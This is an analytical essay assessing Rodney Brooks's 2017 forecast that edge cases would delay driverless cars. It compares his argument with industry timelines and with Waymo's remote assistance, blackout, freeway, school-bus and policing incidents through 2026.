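# Rodney Brooks's "Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars" (2017) and how its forecast of delay held up

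## What Brooks argued in 2017, and the timelines he was answering

*Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an essay the roboticist Rodney Brooks published on his blog in June 2017, is about driverless cars, meaning cars with nobody assigned to take over the driving, either on board or in a vehicle behind. Companies were then promising such cars for around 2020. Brooks thought they would take far longer because of edge cases, situations so rare or odd that a driving system's makers may not have built or trained it to handle them. Each edge case is rare, but there are so many different ones that a car in a city keeps meeting some of them, a problem engineers call the long tail.

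Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT, where he directed the AI Lab from 1997 to 2003 and then its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, until 2007, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which sold robots to factories.

By the end of 2025, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel in five American cities, as Brooks (2026) acknowledged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. We can now ask whether he had the timing right and whether edge cases caused the delay. We also have to ask what counts as self-driving, because Waymo's cars can ask a remote human for advice, and Brooks does not think a car that does so is really driving itself.

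### Levels 4 and 5

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the human has to watch the road. At Level 3, the human may look away but must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving, and handles its own failures, within set limits of place, weather or time. A Level 5 system does the same without those limits, so it can drive wherever a human could.

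Brooks wrote about Levels 4 and 5 only, and said he would "not really make a distinction between them". For much of the essay the distinction doesn't matter, since a car at either level can get stuck behind a garbage truck. But the company that runs a Level 4 car chooses where it goes, and can leave out the worst streets. Robotaxis, the driverless cars that carry passengers on demand, are all Level 4. Nobody claims to have Level 5, as Brooks noted in January 2026. Showing that Level 5 is decades away may therefore do little to predict when robotaxis will arrive.

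Five months earlier, in his first essay on the subject, *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks had distinguished more carefully between Level 4 and Level 5. He expected Level 4 ride-hailing to come to limited areas of major cities, such as parts of San Francisco, where walk signals already keep pedestrians and cars apart. He thought Level 5 over large areas would be "a long time coming". IEEE Spectrum published the print version, *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, in August 2017, and it made the same distinction. Read alone, the June essay makes Brooks seem more pessimistic about robotaxis than he was.

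### What the companies had promised

Ford made the clearest promise. In a press release on August 16, 2016, it said it would have a Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, in high volume and in commercial ride-hailing or ride-sharing service, in 2021. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) includes the full release. Ford's whole test fleet in 2016 was about 30 cars.

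Uber's chief executive was more cautious in public than the company was in its internal projections. Travis Kalanick indicated in 2015 that customers could expect a driverless fleet by 2030, according to Mobility Lab's *Uber’s plan for self-driving cars bigger than its taxi disruption* (2015). In an earlier tweet, which Digital Trends reported, he had called the change a "multi-decade transition" and mentioned 2035. Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit later exposed Uber's planning figures from 2016. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* (2019) quotes a summary by the journalist Jeffrey Rothfeder, who wrote that Uber planned for 13,000 autonomous vehicles by 2019 and raised that figure to more than 75,000 within four months. The plans also called for no human safety drivers by 2020 and robotaxis in 13 of the largest cities in 2022. FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running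 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* gives 2022 as the target year for the 75,000 vehicles, but also reports the plan for 13 cities.

Brooks was about right when he told a reader that Uber had "not too long ago" been talking about 2020 for cars with no driver. Uber was still pursuing a similar timeline after the essay appeared. In November 2017 it agreed to buy as many as 24,000 autonomous cars from Volvo, starting as soon as 2019, if the technology was ready (Huddleston, 2017). Three years later Uber handed its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal (Fortune, 2020).

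Other carmakers had similar dates. VentureBeat collected the timelines of 11 of them in the same month as Brooks's essay. Urbanism Next's summary of the results gives dates from late 2017 to 2030, with every manufacturer expecting at least Level 3 within five years. Some insiders were more cautious. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, told an audience in 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty and was "a bit of both", according to Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017). Lior Ron, co-founder of the self-driving truck company Otto, expected "baby steps" that would begin on wide, quiet streets in the small hours, according to Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road*.

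Brooks has tracked these forecasts for years. In January 2026 he counted 20 predictions by major executives, 18 of which had come due, and wrote that none had come true. He had copied them from the forecasts page of the website Driverless Future as it stood on March 27, 2017. These are some of the entries.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | 2013 | Fully autonomous cars for consumers, able to drive in city traffic | 2020 |
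| Uber | 2015 | The whole fleet driverless | 2030 |
| Tesla | 2015 | Fully autonomous car ready, with legal approval one to three years later | 2018 |
| Baidu | 2016 | A large number of self-driving cars on the road | 2019 |
| BMW | 2016 | Launch of a self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 |
| nuTonomy | 2016 | Commercial robotaxis in Singapore, then fleets in ten cities | 2018, 2020 |
| Ford | 2016 | Driverless cars for ride services, without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 |

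The tally mostly matches the Driverless Future page, though Brooks's total has varied. Brooks (2021) counted 21 predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, and Brooks (2022) counted 23 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*. The forecasts on the page go back to 2012, and not all of them come from company executives; one is from a US transportation secretary. Of the 26 entries now on the page, only three are for dates after 2025. Uber's is one of them, so the company's public forecast has not yet failed, whatever happened to its internal plans.

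Brooks's verdict of "none" is also stricter on some entries than on others. Ford promised a particular product in a particular year, and Brooks does not list it among the companies that have run a robotaxi service in the United States. But the General Motors entry is only a manager's statement that most of the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2020, which on a generous reading fulfilled that forecast. Brooks refused to count the Chandler service because Waymo still had people overseeing the cars remotely. His verdict depends partly on that refusal, though the specific promises failed either way.

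### The argument of the essay

Brooks started with his own neighborhood, Cambridgeport. Its narrow one-way streets have parked cars along both sides, so nothing can get past a vehicle that stops in the travel lane. At least one nearby two-way street has room for only one car at a time, so when two meet, one has to pull over.

Brooks then coined "Carempty" for an autonomous car with nobody inside, and "Careless" for one carrying a person who is not driving and so does not care about the driving. The Carempty mattered more to his case, because ride-hailing companies wanted to stop paying drivers, and a taxi with no driver is empty whenever it is on its way to a customer. A Careless at least has somebody to ask, but Brooks saw problems there too. The passenger might have no license, and might be breaking the law by giving the car detailed instructions. The passenger might also have dementia,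 or be carried away by the power, like the carload of teenagers he imagined shouting orders. The car would need a way to decide whose advice to take.

Most of the essay describes situations in which good driving depends on reading other people or knowing when to break a traffic law. The examples are a stopped vehicle blocking the street, and whether to honk at it; a closed road with no legal way out; police officers and others directing traffic by hand; being pulled over; handwritten parking signs; tow trucks and the tow lot; a collision with a human driver; and refueling. Brooks contrasted these mundane but likely situations with the trolley problem, the philosophers' question about whom a car should kill when it must kill somebody. He supposed that thousands or perhaps millions of neighborhoods besides Cambridgeport would have puzzles of their own.

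Brooks concluded from these examples that legislators would have to write down what autonomous cars may and must do, and would get it right only by trial and error. He thought police forces might need a way to communicate with every make of car, which somebody would have to design, pay for and train officers to use. Charging stations might also have to work without a human to plug in the cable.

Brooks also thought these situations called for perception well beyond what developers had achieved with deep learning, the method most of them relied on, which trains large neural networks on examples. He thought cars might need more automated reasoning too. He suspected that we would want our cars to be "as intelligent as a human" to handle all the edge cases properly.

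These are different explanations of delay, and Brooks did not separate them. If cars need human-level intelligence, robotaxis have to wait for a breakthrough in AI. If the obstacle is agreement among cities, police and manufacturers, cars that already drive well could still spend years waiting for rules. One reader took the first view and said driving was a task for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most things. Brooks did not reply to that comment. His other replies lean toward the second explanation. When a reader suggested an external shut-off switch so that tow-truck operators could work safely, he said the problems there were all "solvable technically", and that the slow part would be agreement and adoption.

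In 2021 Brooks added that "pretty common aspects of normal driving", in most cities and on freeways, had been enough to delay the industry before his own concerns even came into play. He still considered the industry's forecasts wildly overoptimistic, but his 2017 essay may have been right about the delay and wrong about its cause.

### What he forecast

Brooks gave no date in the essay itself. He wrote that it would be "a very long time" before Level 4 or Level 5 cars drove on the streets, especially with nobody in them, and that human driving would probably disappear within the lifetimes of many of his readers.

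In replies to comments, Brooks wrote that driverless cars would take "a decade at least" to reach even partial penetration and many decades to become the default. His own neighborhood might have to wait thirty years. He rejected 2020, the date he said many people had predicted. In the same thread, he cited other people's separate estimate that human-driven cars would take thirty years to disappear after every new car was Level 4 or 5.

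A decade from June 2017 ends in June 2027, and thirty years ends in 2047. Both forecasts are hard to score because Brooks never said what share of cars or trips would count as partial penetration, and "may be thirty years away" commits him to very little. In January 2018 he made forecasts that were easier to score, publishing a table with calendar years attached and promising to review it every New Year's Day until 2050.

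### Templeton's objection

The best criticism of the essay came in its comment section from Brad Templeton, who wrote about self-driving cars and had worked with the delivery-robot company Starship. He accused Brooks of making a common error by thinking briefly about a hard problem on the road and concluding that it would take years or decades to solve. He said an observer using that reasoning fifteen years earlier would have ruled out the progress made since.

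Templeton then described how the developers worked. Their cars recorded every strange event they encountered. Engineers recreated the important ones in a simulator, generated perhaps a thousand variants of each, and tested every new version of the software against all of them. As fleets grew, they would accumulate thousands of human lifetimes of driving, so their records would already include anything one man could notice around his own house. An empty car could avoid streets that were often blocked, unless it had to reach an address there. In the rare case that a car still couldn't handle a situation, it would call a control center, where a person would look through its cameras and decide whether to honk or back up.

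Self-driving cars could be deployed before they handled every rare event. Templeton wrote that the number of failures would never reach zero, and that "the only question is when it gets small enough that you can deploy". Human drivers also fail in strange situations, and we still let them drive.

Brooks replied that Templeton's comments supported Brooks's own argument. He said he talked every week with people working on these cars, including the teams building simulators, and that they all agreed the long tail would take a long time to fill out. He expected everything Templeton described to happen eventually, but said it would be "a long slow process". He added that cars could not avoid difficult streets in Cambridgeport, so by Templeton's own argument there would be no self-driving cars there.

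When another reader proposed remote operators, Brooks guessed that they would be part of the solution and recalled hospital robots that had called a human for help in the same way. He doubted, though, that the necessary networks would cover more than a few places by 2020. In January 2026 he described robotaxis that rely on remote humans as "somewhat less" than Level 4, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view.

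After two rounds, Brooks said he was having trouble finding where he and Templeton disagreed, but they differed on both timing and who would have to adapt. Templeton said that if this list was the worst Brooks could find, self-driving cars would reach Brooks's area much sooner than Templeton had expected, although he gave no year. In *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, a longer reply to Brooks's January essay, Templeton had given as his first law that developers must improve the car to suit the world as it is, because cities change their infrastructure very slowly. Brooks agreed that cities change slowly but still expected that infrastructure changes would be needed.

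The most important difference between Brooks and Templeton for judging the essay is how they treated the streets a car leaves out. Brooks was asking when a car with nobody in it would come down his own street. Templeton thought a service that covered only the easier roads was a real product, which would add streets as the software improved, with human drivers covering the rest. He dismissed Level 5 as "an aspirational science-fiction goal" and thought the SAE levels useless as a classification.

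## Blocked streets, closed roads and dark traffic lights

The first problem on Brooks's list was a vehicle stopped in the only lane. The driver behind has to decide whether to honk, and Brooks thought the right choice depended on who had stopped and why. He sorted the cases on his own street roughly as follows.

| What has stopped | Honk? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Uber or Lyft waiting for a passenger | Softly; a loud honk makes the driver stay put | Wait for the driver to pull over further up |
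| Regular taxi | No use | Wait |
| Driver who is texting | Very gently | Wait for the embarrassed driver to move |
| Car with someone helping a frail person in or out | No, it would be rude and distressing | Wait |
| Garbage truck | No use | Keep well back and take the first side street |
| Delivery truck | No use | Wait, then follow, since it probably won't stop again soon |
| Plumber's truck | Loudly | Wait for the plumber to find a legal space |

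People make these distinctions from small clues, such as the tilt of a texting driver's head seen through the rear window. A Careless could ask its passenger whether to honk. A Carempty could be designed never to honk, but Brooks thought this would slow it down a lot. If empty cars honked freely, they would annoy everyone who lived on the street. He also wondered whether an autonomous car should listen for horns behind it and change its behavior, as we expect human drivers to do.

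Templeton answered that a person in a control center would decide when to honk. The companies did build control centers, but the software on board probably makes that decision. Seven of them described their remote staff to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, in a set of letters that opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and none of the letters mentions honking. Tesla's examples of the commands its staff can send are nudging the car forward or back, locking its doors, rebooting its systems and changing its destination.

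In November 2025, Brooks ran into the larger problem of working out what a stopped vehicle is going to do. It happened outside his house in San Francisco, on a steep hill where two cars can rarely pass each other. A FedEx truck had parked facing uphill to deliver a pallet weighing several hundred pounds, and the nine-foot load stuck out beyond the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and was about to squeeze past on that side. Brooks walked toward it until it backed up and pulled in a little. It tried again within a minute, and then a third time, and he made it back up each time. The car sat still for a while, turned partway round, paused for a few seconds and drove off up the hill.

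Brooks believed that the car had not seen the FedEx driver and could have injured the driver. He also thought that a remote human had eventually told the car which way to turn. He inferred both from how the car moved, although it did stop for Brooks himself each time. Still, the car clearly misjudged the situation. The truck was never going to reverse down the hill, so a human driver would have turned round at the start. Brooks's 2017 rule of waiting behind a delivery truck would also have failed, because the car and the truck were facing each other.

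### The closed junction and remote assistance

One morning in Cambridgeport, Brooks drove to the end of his one-way street, where he meant to turn right at a T-junction. Construction workers had closed the road to the right and put up a small orange "No Entry" sign, about a foot off the ground. Turning left would have taken him the wrong way down another one-way street, and going back would have taken him the wrong way down his own. He broke the law because the only legal choice was to stop.

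A Careless could ask its passenger what to do in that position. Empty cars would either pile up at the junction or each have to decide to drive illegally. A map could show them at most how far they would have to go before they were driving legally again.

Robotaxi companies now handle such situations through remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car while the car keeps control of its steering and braking. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in his letter to Markey. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent certified for that kind of question, who might confirm that the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car checks the advice against its sensor data and can reject it or delay acting on it. In one case Waymo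 filmed, a car waited to take the suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. After responding, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

In remote driving, a distant human steers and brakes the car directly. Connection delays make this dangerous because the human is reacting to a scene that has already changed. Waymo says its median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, and argues that this matters little when the human only gives advice. It has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but has never used it outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take over a car that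 has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

At Brooks's junction, a remote assistant could look through the car's cameras and understand the orange sign, but the legal problem would remain. Staff at May Mobility, another robotaxi company, can approve a move outside the car's normal permitted behavior, which is the kind of approval the car would need. But none of the companies told Markey whether an agent may send a car the wrong way down a one-way street. If Motional's remote staff can't solve a problem, the car stays where it has safely stopped, and the company may send someone to it. On a street like Brooks's, the car could block everyone behind it until that person arrived.

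Some evidence suggests that cars are getting better at handling the simpler obstructions. Getting past unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These figures are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show how often a Motional car needs help.

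### How often the cars ask

No robotaxi company told Markey how often its cars needed human help. Waymo said that its requests for help per mile had fallen materially but withheld the number as a trade secret. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that robotaxis were believed to need human help "every few miles", without saying who believed it. He also reported that Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors shut down, had admitted that humans intervened a few percent of the time.

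Waymo's staffing limits how much help its agents can give the cars. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, or 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty.

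If each request took one minute and agents were never idle, an agent could answer 60 requests an hour, and the fleet could get an answer at most once every 5.7 miles on average. The real rate is probably well below this ceiling, since agents must have some idle time and not all of their work is about driving. But Waymo told Markey that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. At 20 seconds each, the ceiling would rise to one request every 1.9 miles.

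Brooks's "every few miles" is therefore possible, but Waymo's figures don't particularly support it. It also depends on whether he was counting all requests for help or only the advice that cars used. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an agent answers, so a car could ask often and rarely use human advice. Knowing how many miles a car drives between pieces of advice that change its plan would settle this. Markey asked Waymo how often its cars make requests and what share of those requests changed the driving plan, but Waymo declined to tell him either.

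### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Drivers there are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's cars could do this, but sometimes asked a human to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and their requests for confirmation spiked. The people answering the requests fell behind, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already full.

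At a later hearing, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some of the cars may have stopped elsewhere. Video shown at the hearing showed fire trucks and city buses stuck behind Waymos. When the state regulator asked about stalled cars in January, Waymo gave no total and described only a "small number of instances" in which they obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

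During the blackout, Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, which it did (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. In testimony quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, a company representative said Waymo had not stopped service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The representative called the company's delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable".

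Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. I think he is mostly right, and such a failure is easy to make because of the arithmetic of staffing.

Remote assistance is cheap because cars usually need help for unrelated reasons. One car may be stuck behind a garbage truck while another, across town, has reached a closed lane. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 requests in an average hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly count will typically vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so it will rarely exceed 1,100. The company therefore needs only a few spare agents, and they can make up a smaller share of the staff as the fleet grows.

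In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because every car in the affected area sends the same question at about the same time. A bigger fleet makes the peak higher. Once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, the queue keeps growing. Each car in the queue may also be blocking a lane, and the cars stuck behind it may then need help too.

The total amount of work was probably manageable. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have taken about 117 hours, which 70 agents could finish in under two hours. Seventy is the staffing figure for two months later, and some of those agents may have lacked the right certification or been busy with other cities. Even so, the estimate suggests that the requests came too close together or took much longer than usual to answer.

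Waymo responded by having its cars request confirmation less often. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It also began giving the whole fleet specific information about power outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. Brooks compared the checks to a debugging feature that Waymo should have dealt with before deploying at scale. I think the criticism is fair, but Waymo's fix was also the kind of repair that Templeton had described in 2017. The drawback is that Waymo learned how its staffing would fail only when a large part of a city had already lost power.

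Brooks's next worry was an earthquake that knocked out the cellular network as well. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Such a place may be harder to find on a street with parked cars along both sides than on a wide avenue. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that what a car does while it waits for help also affects whether it is truly Level 4.

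California has since adopted rules that let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, according to Sierra Daily News. Robotaxis inside the zone must leave, and others must stay out. This amounts to an electronic version of Brooks's orange sign, and it took legislation, as he had expected. But it covers only closures that an official has declared, which may not include a street that a crew has coned off on an ordinary night.

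### Closed freeway lanes

By 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On May 18 some of its cars drove into active construction zones in the Bay Area. In a post reproduced in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), one passenger wrote that the car had "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police.

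Waymo stopped its freeway service that month. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that in June the company filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones. According to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, Waymo updated its software to better handle construction and emergency closures, and began returning to the freeways at the end of July.

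The problem came back within months. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to the recall documents summarized in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company changed the software again on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three Waymos drove into freeway lanes that workers had coned off. Potter dates an incursion by three cars on Route 101 to November 5, before the update, but the recall documents, which are the better authority, put the three-car incident after it.

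Another Waymo had driven briefly onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere. Waymo says that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury.

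Extra remote staff would probably not have prevented these incidents. The recall notice describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and nothing would prompt a car to request help if it mistook a closed lane for an open one. Even if it did request help, a car at 65 mph travels nearly 500 feet in five seconds, so a prompt answer could still arrive after the car had passed the cones.

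These failures support Brooks, though not quite in the way his essay suggested. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting new situations for which they have no script, which is the long tail Brooks imagined. Roadwork is much more common than that. Waymo knew its cars had trouble with roadwork by May at the latest, recalled them over it and was still having trouble with it in November. That fits better with Brooks's 2021 statement that fairly common parts of driving had been enough to hold the industry back.

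The latest recall covers all 4,488 Waymo vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Before it lets them back, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has set no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and it still carries passengers on ordinary streets. It can follow Templeton's advice to avoid difficult roads and still have a business, because passengers can usually cross a city without using the freeway, though the trip takes longer.

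## Police, emergency crews, tow trucks and passengers

A robotaxi company can't avoid police officers, ambulances or its own passengers the way it can avoid freeways. Much of Brooks's 2017 essay is about situations in which a person has to direct the car, stop it, move it or ride in it. Companies have addressed the problems he raised with better software, new rules and hired workers, in a mix that varies a lot from case to case.

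### Police officers

Brooks began with police officers on foot, who may wave a car through a red light, hold it at a green one, or send it onto the sidewalk to get around an obstacle. The car has to work out what the gesture means and whether the person making it has authority. It should obey crossing guards, road crews, and police officers, whatever weather gear the officers have on. It should probably ignore a delivery driver who only wants it to stop honking.

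In his hardest example, a police officer comes to clear a crowd of empty cars that has built up at the closed junction in Cambridgeport. The officer could show human drivers in a few seconds who goes first, second and third. Brooks was "pretty sure" that no deep learning network of the time could interpret such a sequence of gestures. He wondered whether police would have to learn a new gesture language for driverless cars, and whether every make of car would recognize it. One reader suggested giving officers a government-issued device that would signal nearby cars to obey them.

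California requires companies to provide a two-way link to their cars and respond to first responders within 30 seconds, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). An officer can then explain the problem to a human instead of relying on the car to understand gestures, though a 30-second wait is much longer than a wave of the hand. It is harder to tell how well the cars follow improvised gestures without that help, because the data companies must now report to the DMV include immobilized vehicles and hard braking, but not misread gestures.

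Brooks also asked how police would pull over a driverless car. Early on September 27, 2025, officers on an operation against drunk driving in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them and found nobody at the wheel, Newsday reported. There was no passenger either, judging by the headline of ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025). The car yielded to the lights and siren, and the officers reached a Waymo representative through its communication system, according to a summary on the news aggregator Particle News. If that is right, the software did what Brooks had doubted it could do, at least on this occasion.

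The officers then had nobody to ticket. Their department wrote that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'".

Since July 1, 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. Under the procedure in California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, then either leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review.

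The notice carries no fine, as Wheelfront stresses. The DMV also relies on the accused company to forward the notice, although a company that fails to do so can lose its permit. The DMV told reporters that it would investigate each notice and might restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that could not fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). Those penalties are a much bigger threat than a traffic ticket if the DMV is willing to impose them, and its order of November 11, 2026, barring Waymo from the state's freeways suggests that it is.

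Some authorities could cite driverless cars. In Texas, the Austin school district's police had cited Waymo 20 times when Fox Business published *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, an article about the school-bus violations described below. San Francisco could already ticket parked Waymos, and did so 589 times in 2024, 4,178 times in 2025 and 4,131 times in 2026 up to July 19, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The daily rate in 2026 was about 1.8 times that of the year before, but Waymo's service was also growing, so the cars may not have become any worse at parking. Brooks had asked whether they could read the partly handwritten signs that reserve a space for a moving van. The totals don't show how many tickets involved such signs, but they do show that the cars still break parking rules.

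### Emergency scenes and school buses

On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, wrote to every developer of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, who signed the letter, pointed out that human drivers who obstruct first responders can be fined or even jailed.

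One sentence in the letter bears directly on Brooks's explanation of the delay: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" Morrison was telling developers that they could not excuse these failures as bad luck. A particular fire may have an unusual arrangement of trucks, hoses and smoke, and in that sense emergency scenes do belong to the long tail. But a city has fires and crashes every day, and a company that runs hundreds of cars there should expect to encounter them. As with the closed freeway lanes, the software still handles a common kind of event badly.

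Morrison named no company and gave no counts, so the letter doesn't show how often this happens. He also set no deadline for a repair, although the headline on Popa's (2026) report, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, gave one of the end of July. NHTSA promised only to schedule meetings by then to hear the developers' solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address serious problems.

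Texas and California have gone further. Texas decided to require licenses and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In California, a company that receives an electronic order to clear an emergency zone has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The limit applies only to the company's instruction, so a car caught between a fire engine and traffic may take longer to get out.

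School buses are a simpler test because their signal looks much the same every time and nobody has to interpret a gesture. Drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a stopped bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Yet in September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Austin school district sent the agency a letter documenting 19 cases of Waymos passing its buses illegally. Atlanta's public schools reported six, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

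Waymo found a software fault that let a car slow or stop for a bus and then continue. It updated the software on November 17 and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin district complained that five more incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had made changes to solve the problem. The district wanted the cars to stay away from schools during pick-up and drop-off. In December Waymo announced a voluntary recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Carscoops. Many of the cars had at least begun to stop, so the software had apparently detected the bus but misjudged when the car could go. Fixing that should not require human-level intelligence.

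The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that in a later case a Waymo had passed a bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a human remote agent. According to the title of the board's report, children were boarding. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses the case to challenge every company's promise to the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

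The challenge seems fair. A car can reject advice that conflicts with its sensor data, but it is much less able to catch a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself, and remote assistance exists to answer those questions. Markey's staff also asked whether the cause was a slow connection or an agent without an American driver's license. A slow connection seems unlikely, since a quarter-second delay makes little difference when the bus is standing still. The license question is more serious, because about half of Waymo's remote agents work overseas and need only a local license, but the staff did not establish where this agent was.

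Waymo also trains first responders to deal with its cars at emergency scenes. After the San Francisco blackout, it said it had trained more than 25,000 of them in the United States and abroad. Brooks objected that this makes police officers and firefighters responsible for what the cars can't do, and that they will have more than enough to do in a disaster. He asked whether cities would end up taxing the companies to pay for extra crews, and whether the business could survive the cost.

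California has made some of this training compulsory. Companies must support it and give first responders written instructions for dealing with the car in an emergency or a traffic stop, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Firefighters should be trained for vehicles they are certain to meet. Brooks's point is stronger when applied to the calls crews answer afterwards, because the public pays for each one and a taxi driver would prevent many of them.

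### Tow trucks, open doors and charging cables

A tow operator has to crawl under a car to attach the chains. If the car needs a human driver, the operator can see one running up to move it. Brooks asked how anyone could be sure that an empty self-driving car would not start up because a customer had just summoned it. When a reader proposed an external shut-off switch, Brooks replied that owners would not want the battery disconnected, since a company needs to know where its cars are. The law would also have to specify who could use the switch and what sort of key they would need.

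California now requires companies to give first responders access to a manual override and to explain in their plans how to remove the car from the road. Each company writes its own plan, so an officer may have to learn a different procedure for each make. Police sometimes move the cars themselves. A Nashville officer moved a Waymo that was blocking traffic, according to the site that published *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

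Whether a driverless car is shut down before a private operator tows it depends on who ordered the tow. If Waymo did, its staff can presumably shut the car down first, since they can do so remotely. If the city did, as in Brooks's example of clearing a street for cleaning at seven in the morning, Waymo may not know that the truck is there. As the DMV summarizes them, the California rules give first responders access to the override and don't mention tow operators.

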